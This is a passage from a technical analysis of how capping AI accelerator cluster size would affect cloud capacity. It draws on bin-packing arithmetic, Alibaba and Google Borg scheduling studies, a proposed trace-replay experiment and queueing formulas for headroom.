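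If the published job mix does measure GPU time, a cap of eight would forbid at most about 20 percent of Alibaba's work by restricting training, plus any inference that needs more than one server. In the training-heavy clusters that Zeng and colleagues describe, any cap below 256 would forbid more than half of the work. Because these shares differ so much, an estimate needs a separate figure for each type of fleet rather than a single percentage for the cloud industry.

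The share of work that a cap forbids should be reported separately from the extra capacity that the remaining work needs, because no number of additional small clusters would make a forbidden job legal. Combining the two can make a cap appear to save chips. Suppose a cloud has 1,000 accelerators, 200 of which run jobs above the cap. The remaining work needs 800 accelerators now and would need 840 under the cap. The fleet would shrink by 16 percent, but only because the cloud had stopped doing a fifth of its work. The cap forbids 20 percent of the work, and the rest needs 5 percent more capacity.

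Some owners would respond to a cap by running a 200-accelerator job on 100 accelerators for at least twice as long. Analysts should count such jobs as permitted work at the slower speed, and report how many they counted this way.

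## Packing jobs of different sizes into small clusters

Fitting jobs into clusters is a form of the bin-packing problem, which is to fit items of various sizes into as few equal containers as possible without splitting any item. A training job can't be split between clusters because all its chips must be in one cluster. The free chips in a cluster are therefore useless to a job that needs more of them, even if there are plenty of free chips across all the clusters. Smaller clusters usually leave more chips unused in this way, so a cap can increase the number of chips a cloud needs even when every job is within the cap.

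### Jobs of one size

If every cluster has C accelerators and every job needs s of them, the usable share of a cluster is:

floor(C ÷ s) × s ÷ C

Here "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, because a cluster cannot run part of a job. A cluster of 256 accelerators has room for 2.67 jobs of 96 accelerators each, so it runs two, which occupy 192 accelerators, or 75 percent of the cluster. A cluster of 4,096 runs 42 such jobs, which occupy 98 percent. Under a cap of 256, the same 42 jobs would need 21 clusters with 5,376 accelerators in total, 31 percent more than the cluster of 4,096.

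| Accelerators per job | Usable share, cap of 64 | Usable share, cap of 256 | Usable share, cap of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 75% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 40 | 63% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 96 | Forbidden | 75% | 98% |
| 136 | Forbidden | 53% | 99.6% |
| 256 | Forbidden | 100% | 100% |

Jobs just over half the cap waste the most, because only one fits in each cluster and almost half the cluster stays empty. Thirty jobs of 136 accelerators each fit in one cluster of 4,096 but need 30 clusters of 256, which is 88 percent more capacity. The maximum waste shrinks quickly as jobs get smaller. If at most k jobs of the same size fit in a cluster, less than 1 ÷ (k + 1) of it stays empty, so jobs no larger than a tenth of the cap waste less than 9.1 percent.

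These figures assume that the cloud builds every cluster as large as the cap allows. A cloud whose customers only ran 96-accelerator jobs would build clusters of 192 and waste nothing. But hardware stays in place for years, and customers change their job sizes much more often.

Real job sizes also tend to be easy to pack. Zhou and Wu (2026) note in *COMPASS-ABS* that training software usually splits a model over 2, 4 or 8 GPUs, partly because the standard methods for exchanging data work best with powers of two. In the two production traces they examined, only 0.05 and 0.44 percent of the copies of training programs needed 3, 5, 6 or 7 GPUs. If all job sizes and the cluster size are powers of two, a scheduler that places the largest jobs first leaves at most one cluster partly empty, because every gap is a multiple of the next job's size. However, these shares describe single copies of a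 program within a server, and a whole job can still need a number of GPUs that isn't a power of two, such as 96 for a job that runs twelve eight-GPU copies.

Copies that must share a server already have to fit into groups of eight chips, so a network cap of eight would not change how they pack. The harm would come from forbidding larger jobs.

### Filling the gaps with small jobs

Two 96-accelerator jobs leave 64 accelerators free in a cluster of 256, and eight jobs of eight accelerators would fill that space. How much of the loss a cloud recovers depends on how much of its work is small jobs. The next table compares clusters of 256 with a cluster of 4,096 if all other jobs use 96 accelerators each.

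| Small jobs' share of accelerator-hours | Share of each 256-accelerator cluster in use | Extra capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 31% |
| 5% | 79% | 27% |
| 10% | 83% | 20% |
| 20% | 94% | 7% |
| 25% or more | 100% | 0% |

In the training-heavy clusters that Zeng and colleagues describe, jobs on fewer than eight GPUs use less than 10 percent of GPU time. Those jobs would recover only about a third of the loss in this example, although jobs on 8 to 64 GPUs could fill some of the remaining gaps. Alibaba has more work that can fill gaps, because offline inference makes up about a fifth of its workload. Li and colleagues report that 98.6 percent of that inference runs at low priority, so it can run wherever there is room.

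When clusters are operationally separate, accelerators can sit idle even if there are enough small jobs to fill them, because the jobs are in the wrong clusters. Suppose ten clusters of 256 accelerators each run two 96-accelerator jobs, leaving 64 free in each cluster, and customers also submit small jobs that need 640 accelerators in total. Under a network cap, the small jobs exactly fill the ten gaps. If jobs cannot move between clusters and customers of only five clusters submitted all the small ones, half of those jobs would wait while 320 accelerators stood idle in the other five clusters. Running everything at once would take 320 more accelerators, an increase of 12.5 percent.

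### Racks of 72

Nvidia's current racks hold 72 GPUs, in 18 servers of four, but many large jobs come in blocks of 64. One block leaves two of the servers unused, or 11 percent of the rack. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out these racks, tells customers to use blocks of at most 16 servers, in sizes that divide evenly into 16, so that fewer servers stand idle.

The two leftover servers also protect jobs against breakdowns, which is CoreWeave's main reason for the limit. If 2.5 percent of servers are down at any time and failures are independent, a rack can run a job that needs all 18 servers (72 GPUs) only 63 percent of the time, but it can run a job that needs 16 servers 99 percent of the time.

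Nvidia tested how well small jobs fill the leftover space by simulating 20,000 GPUs running 15,000 jobs over a week, with 2.5 percent of servers down on average. Jobs of 128 GPUs or more used blocks of 64, each confined to one rack. The scheduler placed most of the small jobs on the last two servers of each rack, and the share of GPUs in use came within about 1 percent of what it would have been if jobs could use any free GPU. Nvidia advises limiting jobs that use the large blocks to 90 percent of GPU-hours, which is close to the 89 percent of a fleet that such blocks can fill (64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack).

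The simulation is encouraging for a cap near the size of a rack, but it tested a weaker restriction. A 512-GPU job could still use eight blocks in eight racks, linked by the slower network between them, whereas a cap of 72 GPUs would forbid that job.

Racks can also sit idle under looser caps. A cap of 256 GPUs allows three racks, or 216 GPUs. A 128-GPU job made of two blocks takes most of two racks, and the third cannot run another such job without a rack from another cluster. Without a cap, three racks run one and a half such jobs on average, so the cap would require 50 percent more racks if nothing else could use the third. Clusters of two racks would avoid this loss but would rule out jobs that need three.

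### Waiting for a cluster to empty

Jobs also end at different times, so starting a job nearly as large as the cap wastes a lot of accelerator time. Suppose a fleet is full of small jobs whose remaining running times are spread evenly between zero and ten hours, and a 256-accelerator job reaches the front of the queue. In a cluster of 4,096 accelerators, the scheduler reserves accelerators as they become free and has 256 after about 38 minutes. The reserved accelerators stand idle for 19 minutes on average, which wastes 80 accelerator-hours.

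Under a cap of 256, the scheduler has to empty one whole cluster. That takes ten hours, and the accelerators each stand idle for five hours on average, which wastes 1,280 accelerator-hours. If the large job runs for four days, this idle time adds 5 percent to its accelerator time, compared with 0.3 percent in the larger cluster. A scheduler that could stop or move the small jobs would waste much less.

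Zhou and Wu found the same kind of blockage in an uncapped cluster. They replayed a production trace through seven schedulers in a simulator and examined 90 minutes of one evening. Under each of the six existing schedulers, a job was always stuck at the front of the queue. The cluster had enough idle GPUs in total for that job the whole time under five of them, and for 94.6 percent of the blocked time under the sixth. But more than 90 percent of the stuck jobs needed over 30 completely free eight-GPU servers, and only 20 to 30 were free. The share of GPUs running jobs stayed between 80 and 90 percent.

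Zhou and Wu's own scheduler, which rearranges running jobs after every arrival and departure, was blocked for only about ten minutes in total that evening, which was an extreme case. When they ran all seven schedulers on the full trace, theirs raised the share of GPUs in use by about 2 percent over the best rival. On a second trace, the gain was 0.7 percent.

A cap of 256 chips allows 32 such servers per cluster. A job that needs 31 servers would then have to wait until 31 were free in the same cluster, whereas in the simulation it could use any 31 free servers.

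### Why idle GPUs go unused at Alibaba

Li and colleagues identify four causes of fragmentation in Alibaba's fleet, and a cap would make only some of them worse.

Stranded GPUs are the free ones on a server that is partly in use. If a two-GPU job runs on an eight-GPU server, the other six GPUs are free, but a job that needs all eight has to run elsewhere. Stranding is a major cause of idle GPUs at Alibaba. A network cap would barely change it because the servers would stay the same and one scheduler could still fill them. Under operational separation, each cluster would have its own partly filled servers.

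A shortage of CPU cores is the second major cause. GPU jobs also need CPUs to prepare their data, and a server can run out of CPU cores while some of its GPUs are still free. In Alibaba's test, 5 percent of the idle GPUs were unusable for a request of one GPU and eight CPU cores, but 28 percent were unusable for a request of eight GPUs and 128 CPU cores. A cap on accelerators would not change the number of CPU cores in a server.

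Fractional sharing, in which several jobs run on one GPU, can leave part of the chip idle because it is too small for another job to use. Earlier research concentrated on this problem, but it is now negligible at Alibaba because requests for part of a GPU make up only about 2 percent of the GPUs requested.

Network locality is the cause that most resembles a cap on cluster size. At Alibaba, each access switch connects 32 to 64 servers, or roughly 256 to 512 GPUs of a single type. GPUs on the same switch exchange gradients with 27 percent more bandwidth than GPUs on different switches, so customers with large jobs often ask for all their GPUs on one switch. Those jobs then can't use free GPUs on other switches.

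### Alibaba's switches as a stand-in for a cap

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by counting how many new jobs of 128 or 256 GPUs the fleet could accept at one moment, with 12 CPU cores per GPU. They counted once with jobs allowed to spread over several switches and once with each job confined to a single switch. XPU-A is their name for a chip from a maker other than Nvidia.

| Chip | 128-GPU jobs, across switches | 128-GPU jobs, within one switch | 256-GPU jobs, across switches | 256-GPU jobs, within one switch |
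|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| L20 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| XPU-A | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |
| Any mixture | 144 | 94 | 70 | 35 |

The rule hurts larger jobs more. For the H20, it removes 47 percent of the possible places for 128-GPU jobs and 73 percent of those for 256-GPU jobs, which take up half of one of the largest switches or all of one of the smallest. It matters much less for the XPU-A, which was less popular and so had more whole switches free. A cap would probably follow the same pattern, with the worst losses on the chips in greatest demand.

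Alibaba has about 26,000 H20s, which make up 16.9 percent of its fleet. The 15 jobs lost in the drop from 32 to 17 would have used 1,920 of them, or about 7 percent. The test covers only the free GPUs, and most of the fleet was already in use, so the drop does not mean that Alibaba would need almost twice as many H20s under a cap.

Even the 7 percent figure does not measure the extra capacity a cloud would need under a cap. Li and colleagues tested how many such jobs would fit, but did not show that customers were waiting to run them. Smaller jobs could have used many of the GPUs that the large ones could not. The scheduler had also placed the existing work without having to keep whole switches clear, which it would have to do under a permanent cap.

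The moment may not have been typical either. Thirty-two jobs of 128 GPUs need 4,096 free H20s, or about 16 percent of the total, but jobs hold 95 percent of H20s on average. Li and colleagues do not say whether they counted GPUs with low-priority jobs as free, and doing so might explain the difference. Estimating the extra capacity needed requires fitting the whole workload into both kinds of fleet, as Google has done with its own clusters.

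### Remedies under each form of cap

Clouds already use four methods to reduce fragmentation, so a comparison should assume that the uncapped fleet uses them too. If a cap makes those methods less effective, the lost benefit is part of the cap's cost.

| Method | Under a network cap | Under operational or full separation |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fit placement | Chooses among all clusters | Chooses among the servers of one cluster |
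| Backfilling | Draws small jobs from one queue for the whole fleet | Draws only on the cluster's own queue |
| Migration | Works between clusters if the link is fast enough | Works only within a cluster |
| Resizing | Fits a job to the space in any cluster | Fits a job to the space in its own cluster |

**Best-fit placement** puts each job where it will leave the least free space. If three clusters have 40, 72 and 256 accelerators free and a 64-accelerator job arrives, it goes to the second, which leaves all 256 in the third free for a larger job. Zeng and colleagues tested a packing method of this kind on a cluster of 8,000 GPUs. The share of partly filled servers fell from 8.5 percent to less than 1 percent, and the allocation ratio rose by a median of about 4.6 percent.

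Alibaba applies the same idea to jobs that must spread over several switches. Its scheduler scores each possible split by its entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the job's GPUs on each switch, and prefers low scores. With natural logarithms, an even split over two switches scores 0.69, a split of seven eighths and one eighth scores 0.38, and a job on a single switch scores 0, which is the only score a cap would allow.

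Zhou and Wu prove that if all jobs consist of copies that need 2, 4 or 8 GPUs, best fit with some rearranging after each departure leaves at most two partly filled servers, with no more than six free GPUs between them. In a fleet of 4,096 GPUs under one scheduler, six GPUs are about 0.1 percent of the total. If the fleet were split into 64 separate clusters of 64 GPUs, each cluster could have six free, or 9 percent of the total. That is the worst case under this method, and single-GPU jobs would fill many of the gaps.

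Zeng and colleagues' measurements in smaller inference clusters support the same conclusion. On average, 6.5 percent of servers were partly filled in a cluster of a few hundred GPUs, and the percentage rose as clusters got smaller. The researchers warn against comparing this percentage across clusters of different sizes, because a single partly filled server is a larger share of a small cluster. But that larger share is part of the cost of dividing chips into separate clusters, so an estimate of that cost should include it.

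With backfilling, the scheduler lets smaller jobs use the free GPUs when the job at the front of the queue does not fit. If the large job has waited too long, the scheduler preempts the smaller ones. Compared with a strict queue, this raised the share of GPU-hours assigned to jobs by a median of about 3.6 percent in the 8,000-GPU cluster. Backfilling without preemption also kept the GPUs busy, but jobs of 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs waited much longer because small jobs kept taking the GPUs they needed.

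The order in which jobs run greatly affects GPU utilization in a small cluster. In *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling*, Mamirov (2025) simulated 1,000 mixed jobs on 64 GPUs. Four simple scheduling rules produced utilization of 45 to 67 percent, and the best of three more elaborate ones reached 78 percent. Mamirov did not run the same jobs on a larger cluster, so the results don't show how much of the idle time was due to the cluster's size.

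**Migration.** The scheduler moves running jobs together to free whole servers. Sometimes it has to move one job to make room for another, in what Alibaba calls an ejection chain. Suppose server A runs a single three-GPU job, and servers B, C and D have one free GPU each. No server has room for the job, but the scheduler can empty A in three steps:

1. It moves a one-GPU job from C to D, which leaves two GPUs free on C.
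2. It moves a two-GPU job from B to C, which leaves three free on B.
3. It moves the three-GPU job from A to B.

Alibaba's algorithm divides the fleet into random groups of 500 servers and searches each group for chains of up to three task moves, starting with the servers that are easiest to empty. It repeats the search for up to five rounds. It starts the new copy of a task before stopping the old one to avoid interrupting the service. About 40 percent of tasks are too important to the business to move, but in a replay of two months of records, the algorithm still reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20.2 percent.

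A loose cap of 4,096 GPUs would take away little of this benefit, because the search already works within smaller groups. Alibaba's servers hold about four GPUs on average, so a group of 500 servers has roughly 2,000 GPUs. A cap of 64 GPUs would leave only eight full-sized servers to search. The scheduler could easily find the best arrangement for so few servers, but it would have much less to rearrange.

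Whether jobs can practically move between clusters depends on the speed of the link. Moving a training job took about eight seconds on Zhou and Wu's four test servers, and their simulation results hardly changed when the time per move varied from one to ten seconds. At 1 gigabit per second, a small model's checkpoint would cross in minutes, which may be acceptable for a job that runs for days. But training jobs would in practice have to stay where they are if the link ran at 1 megabit per second.

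**Resizing.** A cluster of 256 accelerators running two 96-accelerator jobs has 64 left. A third 96-accelerator job could use those 64 if it is able to run on fewer. It would take about one and a half times as long if its speed fell in proportion.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering automatic resizing of training jobs in December 2025 (*Introducing elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*). Until then, customers had to stop a job, change its settings and restart it by hand. According to the manual, *Using elastic training in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, the service resizes a job by adding or removing complete copies of the model. The job saves a checkpoint and stops, and the service restarts it with the new number of copies. Customers can choose the allowed sizes and protect a minimum number of copies from preemption, but they must first adapt any training programs of their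 own.

Each change of size takes some time. According to *LiveR* (2026), a paper on faster ways to resize jobs, a model with 14 billion weights on 32 GPUs can take nearly a minute to restart and resume training, even on a fast network. That delay is small for a job that changes size a few times a day.

Resizing is less useful for the largest models because a job can only grow or shrink by a whole copy of the model. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, one copy takes 128 H100s. Under a cap of 256, such a job could run only on 128 or 256 accelerators, so it could not use a gap of 120 idle accelerators.

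## Refitting a real workload into smaller clusters

To measure the effect of dividing clusters, Google packed the work of its own clusters into smaller ones. Its scheduler, Borg, runs nearly all of the company's services, including Gmail and web search, alongside batch data processing. Borg manages machines in groups called cells. Each job runs in only one cell, so separate cells behave much like clusters under operational separation. The median cell has about 10,000 machines, usually in a single building. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) explains that Google builds cells this large to run very large computations and to reduce fragmentation. Google tested the effect on fragmentation using 15 cells.

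### Cell compaction

The method, called cell compaction, keeps the workload fixed and removes machines until the workload no longer fits. Google prefers it to average use, which can be misleading. In one cluster, high-priority jobs had reserved 68 percent of the processor capacity and 48 percent of the memory, so 68 percent of the machines might seem enough. Compaction showed that these jobs needed just over 80 percent. Some free capacity was in pieces too small to use, and some tasks could run only on certain machines. (A task is a part of a job that runs on one machine.)

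Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes, in *Evaluating job packing in warehouse-scale computing* (2014), describe the procedure:

1. Record every machine and task in the cell at one moment.
2. Put the machines in random order, which keeps the mix of machine types roughly constant as the cell shrinks. If the work needs more machines than the cell has, add copies of the whole cell first.
3. Switch off all but the first half of the list, and have the scheduler place every task again from scratch.
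4. If the work fits, try fewer machines. If it does not, try more. Each attempt halves the range of possible answers, so a cell of 10,000 machines takes about 14 attempts.
5. Repeat with a new random order.

Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues ran the procedure 11 times on each of the 15 cells, with different random seeds, and took the 90th percentile, the second-largest result. They reasoned that an administrator wants to be fairly sure the work will fit, and a median would be too small about half the time. The cells came from a snapshot of Google's systems at 2 p.m. on Wednesday, October 1, 2014, and each had at least 5,000 machines. They did the packing in a simulator that contained the real scheduler's code.

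A few tasks have such strict placement requirements that they would stop the shrinking early, so the researchers let up to 0.2 percent of tasks wait. This allowance has a large effect. In the cluster that Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes examined, the work needed 92 percent of the machines if no tasks could wait, 82 percent if 0.4 percent of tasks could, and about 80 percent if 1 percent could.

To test smaller cells, the 2015 team shuffled each cell's jobs, assigned them in turn to 2, 5 or 10 cells, and counted the machines needed. They concluded that smaller cells "would require significantly more machines". They published the amounts only as curves on a graph, so the experiment is better evidence that smaller cells need more machines than of exactly how many more.

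The curves also measure overhead against a single cell that compaction has already shrunk, whereas real cells keep machines free for growth, failures and surges. The overhead can therefore differ from the extra capacity a company would need. Suppose compaction shrinks a cell of 10,000 machines to 8,000, and the same work divided among ten cells needs 9,600. Google's measure gives an overhead of 20 percent. If the company still keeps 2,000 machines free, its fleet grows from 10,000 to 11,600, or by 16 percent. If the free machines must grow in proportion, the fleet grows by 20 percent.

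### Separate services, private cells and fixed sizes

The same team tested three other changes and did state the results in numbers.

| Change | Additional machines or resources |
|---|---|
| User-facing and batch work in separate cells | 20–30% in the median cell |
| A private cell for each large user | 20–150% across five cells |
| Requests rounded up to powers of two | 30–50% in the median cell |

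Separating user-facing work from batch work is costly because services reserve capacity for rare surges, and Borg runs batch jobs on much of that capacity when the services aren't using it.

Private cells are the closest of the three to operational separation. The table's result covers users whose work took up at least 100 tebibytes of memory (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). Giving each of these users a private cell required 2 to 16 times as many cells. The results varied widely even though all five cells belonged to the same company and used the same scheduler.

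The third test rounded up the processor and memory requests of high-priority jobs, as if Google rented out machines in a few standard sizes. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If requests are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one power of two and the next, the average request is 1 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44, times the lower power. Rounding every request up to the higher power adds 39 percent to the total. A cap could have a similar effect if a cloud rented out only whole clusters of 32, 64 or 128 accelerators. A customer who needed 40 would have to take 64, although jobs that already use powers of two would lose nothing.

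### Does sharing slow programs down?

Programs that share a machine compete for its processor and memory, so a crowded cell might need extra machines to make up for lost speed. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues checked this by measuring cycles per instruction, the number of processor clock ticks a program needs for each step. A program limited by the processor takes twice as long if it needs twice as many cycles per instruction.

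Over a week, the researchers sampled about 12,000 high-priority tasks. Each additional task on a machine raised the other tasks' cycles per instruction by 0.3 percent. Tasks averaged 1.58 cycles per instruction in shared cells and 1.53 in dedicated ones, so they ran about 3 percent slower in shared cells. But dedicated cells might run different kinds of programs, so the researchers also measured Borg's own small control program, which runs on every machine. It averaged 1.43 cycles per instruction in shared cells and 1.20 in dedicated ones, where it ran 19 percent faster. They think this figure somewhat favors dedicated cells because it gives too much weight to lightly loaded machines.

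Sharing saves machines even if the 19 percent figure is right. Work that fits on 100 shared machines would need 120 to 130 if Google separated services from batch jobs. If everything then ran 1.19 times as fast, the work would need 101 to 109 machines. At the lower end, sharing saves only one machine, but faster processing would not reduce the need for memory or disk space.

For accelerators, this offsetting gain would probably be smaller still, because a cap on cluster size does not change how many programs run on each server. Alibaba, for example, runs CPU jobs on its GPU servers to use spare cores. Li and colleagues found that the median SM utilization of GPU training was 10 percent lower on servers where those jobs used most of the cores. A cap would not remove this slowdown.

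### How far the result applies to accelerators

Several differences would make the loss larger for accelerators than for Google's machines in 2014. Borg places tasks one at a time, and many are small enough to fit into almost any gap. Half of the machines ran nine or more tasks, and a fifth of the lower-priority tasks requested less than a tenth of a processor core. Training jobs, by contrast, often need whole servers, and all of their tasks must start together.

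Google's smaller cells were also still large. Dividing a median cell by ten leaves 1,000 machines in each part, while a cap of 256 accelerators allows only 32 eight-GPU servers. Alibaba's H20s would form 7 clusters under a cap of 4,096, about 100 under a cap of 256 and about 400 under a cap of 64. Only the split into 7 is within the range that Google tested.

The fixed size of capped clusters also matters. In Google's experiment, each smaller cell could be as large as its share of the jobs required, but a cap sets a maximum. Suppose seven clusters of 32 servers must run the following 56 jobs, which together need all 224 servers.

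| Servers per job | Jobs | Total servers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 12 | 4 | 48 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 |

Under a network cap, the scheduler can pair each 20-server job with a 12-server job, filling four clusters, and put the rest in the other three, so the cloud needs no extra capacity. If the cloud instead assigns jobs at random, eight to each cluster, there is a 61 percent chance that at least two of the 20-server jobs land in the same cluster, which cannot run both at once.

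Other differences would reduce the loss. Google's cells contain many types of machine, and tasks request processors and memory in varying proportions. Users can also limit how many of a job's tasks share a machine, so that a machine failure does less damage. A job with 800 tasks and a limit of one per machine needs a cell of at least 800 machines, even if the cell's other work would fit on 500. Accelerator jobs have fewer such complications. Most of Alibaba's jobs specify a single GPU model, and job sizes tend to be powers of two.

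Assigning jobs to clusters in rotation also overstates the loss under a network cap, because a scheduler with information on every cluster would place each job better. Rotation may understate the loss under operational separation, because it spreads each customer's jobs across all the clusters. Real customers would keep their work together, so each customer's busy periods would fall on the same cluster.

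The balance probably depends on how tight the cap is. A network cap of 4,096 chips should add less overhead than Google's splits did, because each cluster would still have more than 500 similar servers and the scheduler could still choose among clusters. Operational separation into clusters of 256 chips could easily add more overhead than Google's splits.

### Repeating the experiment on Alibaba's trace

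Alibaba's public trace has most of the data needed for a similar experiment. It records job types, priorities, requests for GPUs and CPU cores, running times, server capacities and network layout.

1. Choose several busy moments, such as weekday afternoons, from the last 75 days, when the execution records are nearly complete. Google needed only one snapshot per cell, but half of Alibaba's jobs finish within about five hours, so the mix changes quickly.
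2. Treat each GPU model as a separate stock, and keep the boundaries of Alibaba's 17 existing clusters in the uncapped fleet.
3. Reassemble the jobs. The parts of a training job must go into one cluster together, whereas the copies of an inference model can be placed separately. The field that links a job's records is often empty, so it is safest to run the experiment twice. Treating unlinked records as separate jobs gives a low estimate of the loss. Grouping records that start together and make identical requests gives a high one.
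4. Remove the jobs that exceed the cap from both fleets and report their share of GPU-hours separately.
5. Compact the uncapped fleet. Alibaba has about 3,300 servers' worth of H20s at eight GPUs each, so 12 attempts would find the smallest number that works. The packing must count CPU cores as well as GPUs. An eight-GPU H20 server may have 192 cores.
6. Fit the same jobs into clusters of the permitted size, adding whole clusters until everything fits. Under a network cap, the scheduler may use any cluster.
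7. For operational separation, assign each department or user to clusters before placing any jobs. The assignment should use demand from earlier weeks, and the test should use later ones. An assignment based on the same snapshot would assume that the cloud knew in advance what its customers would run.
8. Repeat with 11 random seeds, take the 90th percentile for each fleet, and divide one by the other.

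If the uncapped fleet shrinks to 3,000 servers and the same work needs 98 clusters of 32 servers, or 3,136 in total, the clusters require 4.5 percent more servers.

### Choices that can distort the answer

The order in which the scheduler places jobs can matter as much as the cap. Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes packed the tasks of one cluster in several orders. Placing them in order of arrival took 60 percent of the original machines, while starting with the tasks that needed the most memory took 75 percent, or a quarter more machines for the same work. In another cluster, arrival order was not the best. A cloud provider would adjust its scheduler to suit small clusters, so the fairest comparison would use the best result from several orders for each fleet.

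Computing the best packing is impractical for a fleet of this size. When Li and colleagues looked for the best rearrangement of jobs, a standard solver took about five minutes for 25 servers and two days for 100. The comparison therefore has to use approximate methods, and some of the measured difference between the fleets will come from the method.

Google's allowance for waiting tasks also needs changing, because a large training job can be a tiny share of all tasks. Suppose a snapshot contains one 256-GPU job split into 32 tasks and 19,968 tasks that use one GPU each. The large job makes up 0.16 percent of the tasks but uses 1.3 percent of the GPUs, and the experiment could leave it out without exceeding Google's limit of 0.2 percent of tasks. It is also the job most likely to be hard to place in a small cluster. The allowance should be a share of GPUs, and a training job should count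 as running only if all its tasks have been placed.

Low-priority jobs hold about a quarter of Alibaba's GPUs, and many that appear in a snapshot are running only because chips happened to be free. Requiring the capped fleet to run all of them at that exact moment would treat flexible work as urgent and overstate the number of chips the fleet needs. Leaving them out would ignore work that the cloud still has to do. One solution is to size both fleets for high-priority jobs first, then check that the remaining chips can supply the same number of low-priority GPU-hours over a week.

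A snapshot also cannot show how long jobs wait for space. Measuring that requires replaying the trace, with jobs arriving and finishing as they originally did. Capacity is then added to the capped fleet until its waiting times match those of the uncapped one. At Alibaba, the median wait is one second, and nine out of ten high-priority tasks start within 101 seconds. Google's researchers avoided such replays partly because of how much computing they require. Replaying four hours of a medium-sized cluster took them more than an hour, and at that speed replaying 75 days would take at least 19 days.

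Simpler simulators leave out some detail to save time. *Accurate Simulation of Distributed Training Jobs with Network Contention Modeling* (2026) describes one called MoSIM, which also estimates how much training jobs slow down when they compete for the network. It needs a trace, each job's training setup and a description of the servers, but no real GPUs. Users can add their own scheduling rules, so they could write one that keeps each job within a capped cluster.

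### Replays that come close

Nobody appears to have published a replay of the Alibaba trace in divided clusters. The closest experiments use older records and address somewhat different questions.

*TRANSIT* (2026) describes a way to let training jobs continue on fewer GPUs. One test replayed the jobs of Seren, one of the two Acme clusters, on 32 racks (1,024 GPUs) instead of 72 (2,304 GPUs). With the new method, the average job used 5.8 to 10.9 percent fewer GPU-hours on the smaller cluster than on the full-sized cluster without it. This is an encouraging sign that resizing jobs could help, but the test can't show how much capacity dividing a cluster would waste, because it shrank one cluster instead of dividing it and changed how the jobs ran at the same time.

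*DeepShare* (2026) simulates splitting the jobs of Venus, an older Chinese GPU cluster, among 12 virtual clusters with fixed quotas of 4 to 32 GPUs. It assigns jobs using a formula applied to each user's ID number, so all of one user's jobs stay together. For operational separation, that would be a more realistic rule than assigning jobs in rotation. However, the simulation was meant to test a scheduler under quotas, and it doesn't provide the comparison with an undivided fleet needed to estimate extra capacity.

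The operators of Venus and three related clusters had already divided them in practice. In *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021) examined six months of records from these clusters, which had 6,416 GPUs in total. In the cluster whose groups they describe in detail, one group had 208 GPUs and the others had 32 to 96. They found that the fixed boundaries caused long queues. They measured the effect in waiting time rather than chips, but the same records could be used to run Google's experiment in reverse, by replaying the jobs without the boundaries and counting how many GPUs could be removed before the queues grew as long as the real ones.

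## Headroom for fluctuating demand

Google's researchers packed a fixed set of jobs, but users' demand changes from minute to minute. A cloud therefore keeps some capacity free for peaks, and small isolated clusters need more of this headroom in total than one large pool. In the calculations below, an instance is one running copy of a model, on however many accelerators it needs, and the load is the average number of instances that users keep busy.

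### Why separate queues need more capacity

Suppose ten instances each have their own queue and each is busy 80 percent of the time. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory (requests arrive independently and answering times follow an exponential distribution), 80 percent of requests wait, and the average wait is four times the average answering time. If the same ten instances share one queue, 41 percent of requests wait, and the average wait falls to a fifth of the average answering time.

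A shared queue shortens waits without making the instances any faster. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) explains that with separate queues, an instance can stand idle while a request waits for a different one. A shared queue prevents this. A cloud with separate queues can match the shorter waits only by adding instances.

### The square-root rule

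How many it must add follows from how much random demand varies.

1. Imagine first that there are always enough instances. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With an average load of a, the standard deviation is √a.
2. For large loads this distribution is close to a normal curve. A cloud with a + β√a instances therefore runs short with a probability that depends only on β. At β = 1.65, demand exceeds capacity about 5 percent of the time.
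3. Now divide the load equally among k isolated clusters. Each has a load of a/k and needs headroom of β√(a/k). Together they need k × β√(a/k), which equals √k × β√a.

Splitting the demand evenly among k clusters multiplies the total headroom by √k. With a load of 1,000 and β = 1.65, one pool needs 52 spare instances, or about 5 percent of the load. A hundred clusters with a load of 10 each need about 5.2 spare instances each, or 522 in total, which is about 52 percent of the load.

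Step 1 leaves out the queue that forms when every instance is busy, so the rule slightly understates the share of requests that wait. In a large pool, the true share is 1 ÷ (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β)), where φ(β) is the height of the standard normal curve at β and Φ(β) is the area to its left. For β = 1.65, the share is 6.1 percent.

The rule is also an approximation for small clusters, but the Danish engineer Erlang's formulas give exact answers. Let B(s) be the share of requests that a system with s instances would turn away if it had no queue. Starting from B(0) = 1, each value follows from the one before:

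B(s) = a × B(s − 1) ÷ (s + a × B(s − 1))

The share of requests that wait when there is a queue is then:

C = B(s) ÷ (1 − (a/s) × (1 − B(s)))

A cluster with a load of 10 makes 10.2 percent of requests wait if it has 15 instances and 5.7 percent if it has 16, so it needs 16 to do as well as the large pool. The next table shows how many instances are needed when the same total load is divided in other ways and no more than 6.1 percent of requests wait.

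| Clusters | Load per cluster | Total instances, square-root rule | Total instances, exact | Extra capacity, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,052 | 1,053 | None |
| 10 | 100 | 1,165 | 1,180 | 12% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,522 | 1,600 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,650 | 4,000 | 280% |

The rule works well for loads down to about 100 but is too optimistic below that, partly because nobody can buy a fraction of an instance. If an instance takes eight accelerators, the third row describes isolated clusters of 128 accelerators, the pod size in Scher and Thiergart's example.

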